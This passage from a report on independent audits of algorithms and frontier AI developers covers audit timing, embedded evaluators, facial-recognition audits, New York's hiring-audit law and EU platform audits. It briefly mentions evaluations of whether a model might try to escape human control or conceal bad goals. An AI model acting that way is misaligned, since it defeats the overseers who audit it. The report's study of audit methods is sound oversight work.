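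With continuous monitoring, software checks the system all the time. It might send the pharmacy's chatbot the same 1,000 questions every night and alert the auditor if the answers get worse. This would catch a faulty update within a day but miss failures that the questions don't cover. False alarms are also a problem. If the auditor tracks 200 measurements and each raises a false alarm once in 400 days, the auditor will get one every other day on average, and people may start to ignore them.

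| Timing | Best for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Governance, security procedures, safety culture | Models that come and go between audits |
| After a release or incident | New models, major updates, the causes of a failure | Gradual changes and incidents nobody has noticed |
| Continuous | Daily behavior, settings, filters | Anything nobody thought to measure |

Brundage and colleagues would use all three, choosing among them for each part of the company according to how quickly that part changes. Most of what they describe is still a plan, but developers have begun to let assessors stay longer. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,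 Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. For the developer with four releases a year, a quarterly report could cover each model while people were still using it. The assessors would also need a way to raise urgent problems between reports, which GovAI recommends too. The longer they stay, though, the more likely they are to become friendly with the people they assess, as factory auditors seem to do.

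### Whether grades promise too much

Some researchers doubt that anyone knows enough about these risks to grade an audit of them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Grading an audit with a numbered level could make an educated guess look like a measurement.

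Even the measurements can be very rough. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. It estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A company that promised extra safeguards for any model above 24 hours couldn't tell from this result whether it had to provide them.

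Sharp thresholds can also mislead when the measurements look precise. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the report, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. "Less than two" was consistent with that number but didn't show how close the company was to the threshold.

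These are good objections to grading how dangerous a company is, but the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how thoroughly the auditor investigated, which is much easier to establish. Anyone with the auditor's records can check whether the work took three weeks or three months, whether the auditor saw the model's weights, and how many employees it interviewed. The weak point is inferring a degree of confidence from this work. Nobody has shown that an AAL-2 audit of a frontier developer finds more of the serious problems than an AAL-1 audit does, although that seems very likely.

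Brundage and colleagues suggest testing how precise auditors' judgments are by checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If one team calls the risk very low and another calls it moderate, readers should treat both ratings with caution. Tests with planted flaws would show how many flaws each level of audit finds.

Without grades, readers have to guess how much work supports a conclusion, and the expectation gap in accounting suggests that many will guess too high. METR's 10-week review in 2025 and the lightweight one in 2026 have similar titles and appeared on the same organization's website. A company could quote either as an "independent review by METR". Jurkovic and colleagues prevented some of this confusion by describing their scope and access at the top of the page. A description like theirs is more informative than a grade, but a headline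 or an advertisement will usually leave it out, whereas a grade like "AAL-1" is short enough to include.

Grades have a similar weakness, since a company could advertise "AAL-2" as though it were a safety rating. They probably still mislead less than giving no grade, provided the auditor prints the verdict next to the level and grades the main claims separately. METR already does something close to this. A single overall grade for its review of Opus 4.6 would have hidden METR's uncertainty about whether the model could conceal bad goals, which may be what a cautious reader most wants to know.

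## Whether audits of algorithms have changed what companies do

An auditor who finds that a hiring tool is unfair usually has no power to stop anyone from using it. Diakopoulos points out that audits only supply information, which other people have to understand and act on. Those people may be the company's managers, a regulator, customers or a court.

### How a finding leads to a change

If an auditor finds that a pharmacy's chatbot recommends dangerous doses for babies, the pharmacy may fix the problem before the report comes out, because it would rather have customers read about a repair than a danger. Financial audits work largely this way, so the published accounts show little of what the audit changed. METR's 2025 review similarly led Anthropic to recheck a statement about its training and revise its risk report. Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether a review has ever changed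 a frontier developer's decision to release a model.

If the pharmacy does nothing, a regulator may be able to force it to act. The FAA can forbid airlines to fly a type of aircraft until they repair a fault. A fine is weaker, because a company can decide that paying it is cheaper than fixing the problem. Regulators may also act only on the worst results, which is probably why honest audits in Gujarat reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants.

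Customers can switch companies and people who have been harmed can sue, but only if they learn what the auditor found. Illinois will require frontier developers to publish redacted audit reports for roughly this reason. Publication is more useful to a parent who reads about a pharmacy's chatbot and can use a different pharmacy than to a job applicant, who can avoid an employer's software only by not applying.

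The effect of publicity is easy to overestimate. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and in 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that this had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. Their finding became a standard argument for publishing inspection results. In 2019 Daniel Ho, who later worked with Raji on *Outsider Oversight*, and two colleagues re-examined the data and found no such effect. A salmonella outbreak in southern California had raised admissions before the grades appeared, so admissions would have fallen anyway. The best-known evidence on algorithms has the same problem.

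### Gender Shades and the companies it named

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of software that guessed whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of test photos contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Anyone could pay to use the software, so the researchers didn't need the companies' permission to test it.

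The overall error rates were about 6% for Microsoft, 10% for Face++ and 12% for IBM. No company's software misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but the error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%.

Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies about the results before publishing them. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies that Gender Shades had not named, Amazon and Kairos. They published the comparison in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. The products have long since changed, so the figures are useful only as a record of how companies responded.

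| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and the new versions made far fewer mistakes on the same photos. IBM's, for example, misclassified 46 of the 271 darker-skinned women, down from about 94. Chance can't plausibly explain improvements this large.

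It is less certain that being named caused the improvements. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how much they had improved by 2018. If Amazon's error rate was 50% in 2017, it fell by about 19 percentage points without any public criticism, roughly as much as Microsoft's and IBM's did. If it was 32%, Amazon hardly improved at all, and the evidence that publicity made the difference would be much stronger. Buolamwini and Gebru also didn't choose at random which companies to name, so the companies differed in other ways. IBM said it had already been working on a better version.

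The improvement may also have been narrower than it looks. The companies knew which kind of test they had failed and could have tuned their software to do well on photos of politicians. Photos of different people, taken in worse light with worse cameras, would have been a better check.

Even so, Gender Shades probably sped up the improvements. Microsoft cut its errors on darker-skinned women by more than 90% in just over a year, and presumably could have done so earlier. The software was also easier to fix than most algorithms. A company could retrain it on more varied photos, release it to every customer at once and advertise the higher accuracy. An employer that finds its hiring tool unfair may have to change how it chooses people, which is slower and might make it look guilty.

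Gender Shades also affected what other people measured. According to Raji and colleagues, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that regularly tests facial recognition software, had not measured differences between demographic groups before Gender Shades. When it did, in 2019, it found that the software was up to 100 times as likely to misidentify someone Asian or African American as to misidentify a white man. NIST tests whether software can match a face to an identity, which is a different task from guessing gender and has more serious consequences if the police use it.

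In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software, Amazon suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft promised not to sell to American police departments until a federal law regulated the technology. The immediate cause was the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, but for two years campaigners had strengthened their case by citing the error rates that audits had found.

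By then the argument had moved beyond accuracy to whether software should guess people's gender at all, which no error rate could settle. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its gender-guessing feature, although it had become very accurate on the original test. Trying to fix the error rates also raised a problem of consent. In 2019 IBM released a collection of about a million faces from the photo site Flickr to help researchers make the technology fairer, but many of the people in the photos had never been asked.

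### A law that employers can define away

New York City's hiring law, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, was meant to make such tests routine. It defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Employers must have the audit done every year, post a summary, and tell candidates that they are using an automated tool. The penalty is \$500 to \$1,500 per violation per day. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

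A few months later, 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). These low numbers may not mean that many employers broke the law, because the students couldn't tell which employers it covered. If a quarter of the 391 used a covered tool, 18% of those roughly 98 employers had posted the required audit, but if only a twentieth did, the share was 90% of about 20.

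*Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty. When outsiders can't find an employer's audit, they can't tell why. The employer might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have put the report somewhere hard to find. It might also have had an audit and decided to hide the result.

Employers can often decide for themselves whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So two employers using the same software can have different duties.

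Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a combined score that is 40% software score, 35% recruiter's rating and 25% experience. The law applies because the software has the largest weight. If the employer swaps the first two weights, it can truthfully tell the city that the recruiter's rating has more weight, and the law probably no longer applies. But the software may still have the most influence. If it gives scores anywhere from 0 to 10 while the recruiter rates nearly everyone 7 or 8, the software can move an applicant's total by $0.35 \times 10 = 3.5$ points, while the recruiter can usually move it by only $0.40 \times 1 = 0.4$.

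Employers also have a reason to keep a bad result private. If posting a low impact ratio carried a 10% chance of a discrimination lawsuit costing \$5 million, publishing would cost an average of \$500,000. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for breaking the city's law at \$547,500 a year, or \$1,500 a day, though the law doesn't make clear whether each applicant or job posting would count as a separate violation. An employer certain to pay this maximum would do slightly better by publishing. With only a 1% chance of paying it, not publishing would cost an average of about \$5,500.

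This makes it hard to learn much from the audits that employers do post. Nearly all the impact ratios the students found were above 0.8. Suppose 100 employers had their tools audited and half the tools fell below that benchmark. If 40 of the employers with good results published them and only two of those with bad results did, 95% of the published audits would look good.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer search, which found 116 audits in 44 reports published between July 2023 and November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, although the law may not cover much of it. The city keeps no central collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and studying the audits. Some employers and auditors had replaced the first year's audit with the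 second year's at the same web address, so the two could be compared only if somebody had saved a copy of the first.

Gerchick and colleagues also showed that missing data could hide failures. If a tool selects 50 of the 100 men who state their sex and 45 of the 100 women who do, its impact ratio is 0.9. But if another 100 women applied without stating their sex and the tool selected 30 of them, it selected 75 of 200 women in total, or 37.5%, and the true ratio is 0.75. Many of the audited tools could have failed the four-fifths rule in this way, but this isn't evidence that they did, since including the missing applicants could also have improved the ratios.

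The law created a market for auditors, including the one that examined Eightfold's interviewer, and gave the public a little more information about some tools. Some employers stopped using the software, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That might have helped or harmed applicants, depending on whether the recruiters who took over were fairer than the software. No law requires employers to test their recruiters for bias and publish the results. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or just made it harder to monitor.

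### What the Comptroller found

The State Comptroller, New York's chief financial watchdog, examined how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

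The department had received very few real complaints. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, cited the low number to the City Council in June 2025 while describing an "education-first approach". In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she also admitted that the department had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new money to acquire any. The test calls suggest that complaint numbers were a poor measure of how well employers were behaving.

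DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, none of them proven, concerning the auditors' independence, the data they used and where the companies posted the results. Employers that publish audits are probably among the more careful ones, so a thorough check of the others might well find more.

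DCWP could have asked the city's technology office for help but mostly hadn't. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why so few people complained, set up a way to look for violations without a complaint, or commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said it lacked resources and there was no evidence of widespread noncompliance, which is a weak defense because the agency has declined to look for that evidence.

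*Null Compliance* states that the law gives DCWP no powers to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. Either way, the department can read what employers publish.

In January 2026, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), an April review, describes cases over delivery workers' pay and employment agencies' illegal fees, but none under the hiring law. In the fall, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. By November the department had more money and staff and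 a new division for research and analysis. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

New York City employers now have more reason to expect an inspection, but the definition that lets them exempt themselves has not changed. The city's newest law on the subject, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. Connecticut borrowed parts of New York's approach but left out the audit. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that from October 2027 Connecticut employers must tell applicants what a tool is for and what data it uses. Courts there may consider an employer's bias tests in discrimination suits, which gives employers some reason to run tests but does not require them to publish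 the results.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids the main weakness of New York's law. The European Commission decides which very large online platforms and search engines must have an audit, and publishes the list. A company can challenge its designation in court, but it can't decide for itself that the law doesn't apply.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, as in finance. The fee can't depend on the result, and a firm can't audit the same platform for more than 10 years in a row or have sold the platform related services in the previous year. In the first round, EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a start-up that specializes in auditing algorithms.

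For each duty in the law, such as explaining to users why their posts were removed, the auditor rates the platform as positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that missed one requirement can therefore get the same overall opinion as one that ignored most of them, so readers have to look at the details to tell them apart.

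The platform then has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. It must adopt them or explain why not and what it will do instead. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential material from the public version, but the Commission gets the full text, whereas officials in Illinois will be entitled only to the redacted one. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the law, while New York's employers face no comparable penalty.

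The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Auditors typically found that a platform had met most of its duties and fallen short on a few, and the platforms' responses listed corrections, many of them to procedures and documents. Most of these changes would probably not have happened as soon without the audits, but they provide little evidence about whether the platforms became safer.

Part of the difficulty is that auditors have no agreed standard for some of what they must check. They can easily check whether a platform gives users a way to appeal, but the law also requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to children's health, and nobody has agreed on how much reduction is enough. An auditor can confirm that a video app reminds teenagers to take a break after an hour, but would need an experiment to find out whether they take one, and a much longer experiment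 to find out whether the breaks improve their health. The EU's detailed rules require the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, so an auditor short of time may end up judging the platform by those benchmarks. The rules appeared only in February 2024, partway through the first year that the audits covered.

In several of the first reports, the auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, although these were the duties on which readers most needed an outside opinion. Their caution is understandable, because a firm that cleared a platform shortly before the Commission fined it would look incompetent, and one that found against the platform might be giving the Commission evidence against its own client. But an accountant whose client is under investigation by the SEC still examines the disputed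 part of the accounts and, if there is too little evidence, disclaims an opinion for that reason.

The Commission has mostly relied on its own investigations. It opened its case against X in December 2023 and announced provisional findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading blue check marks, a poor advertising library and obstructing researchers. In April 2024 it opened a case over a TikTok feature that rewarded people for watching videos, and within four months TikTok had promised to withdraw the feature from the EU permanently, which is faster than any annual audit could have worked.

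The audits may still have been useful, because the Commission can't investigate every duty of every platform. They may have led platforms to fix many small problems before those problems needed an investigation, and the reports give the Commission a list of places to look. But a platform that corrects something after an audit may have been worried about the auditor, the Commission or the newspapers, and there is no group of similar platforms without audits to compare it with.

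### When an audit protects the company

Some critics think audits can be worse than useless. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification". Organizations learn to produce whatever auditors can check, so their paperwork improves, but their work may not. The same might happen with algorithms under New York's law. An employer that gets its impact ratio above 0.8 can post an official-looking document, but the ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers or treats disabled applicants fairly.

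Mökander draws a more hopeful lesson from Power. Regular, open procedures can help people with competing interests trust one another, even if no audit removes every risk. That is true, but trusting a company only helps people if the company deserves it. A job applicant who is reassured by a meaningless audit, for example, is worse off than one who remains suspicious.

Clearview AI, the facial recognition company that claimed full accuracy, borrowed a respected test and changed what it measured. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had tested Amazon's software by comparing photos of members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots. None of the members were in the mugshots, so all 28 matches the software made were mistakes. In 2019 a panel working for Clearview searched for 834 legislators in the company's collection of billions of pictures from the internet. That collection must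 have included many pictures of the legislators, so nearly every search had a correct match to find.

The panel's test showed that Clearview's software was good at finding well-known people, but not how often it would wrongly identify someone who wasn't in the collection, the danger the ACLU had tested for. The ACLU rejected the comparison, and in 2020 it sued Clearview under an Illinois privacy law. In the settlement two years later, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies in the United States, without anyone having to establish how accurate the software was.

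Companies can also use an audit of one problem to draw attention away from others, which can mislead people even if everything in the audit is true. Raji and colleagues mention critics who accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of concentrating on fairness, which is relatively easy to measure, and neglecting privacy, misinformation or whether the product worked.

In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned lawmakers that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives New York's hiring law as an example of poor design, and considers the law's scope too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. The Center calls writing good policies for outside assessment "devilishly tricky",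 though it doesn't oppose such assessment.

### Whether better design would help

Raji and colleagues agree with much of this criticism but blame the way particular audits are set up, such as who chooses the auditor and what happens after the report. Lawmakers can often change these features without giving up on auditing.

New York's failures fit that account fairly well. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format, so that finding them doesn't take hundreds of hours and old results don't disappear. The city could also make every large employer file a short statement each year, listing the hiring software it uses and explaining why the law does or doesn't cover it. An employer that left out a tool would be making a false statement, which is riskier than posting nothing. DCWP could pick 50 of these statements at random and check them, without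 waiting for a complaint.

Blaming the design can excuse any failure, because an audit's supporters can always find some feature that was missing. The argument needs examples in which somebody changed the design and got better results. The Gujarat trial is the best one available, and there is no such trial for algorithms. Gender Shades comes closest to showing that a test can change a product, and it had few of the features that lawmakers usually ask for. Nobody had accredited the researchers, the companies gave them no special access, and no law required a correction. But the researchers chose the question themselves, anyone could understand the answer, and the companies could fix the problem without much expense.

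Even features that are easy to redraft may be politically hard to change. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying helped shape New York's definition of a covered tool. The people who stood to benefit from the loophole were therefore at least partly responsible for it, and they will presumably defend it if the city tries to close it.
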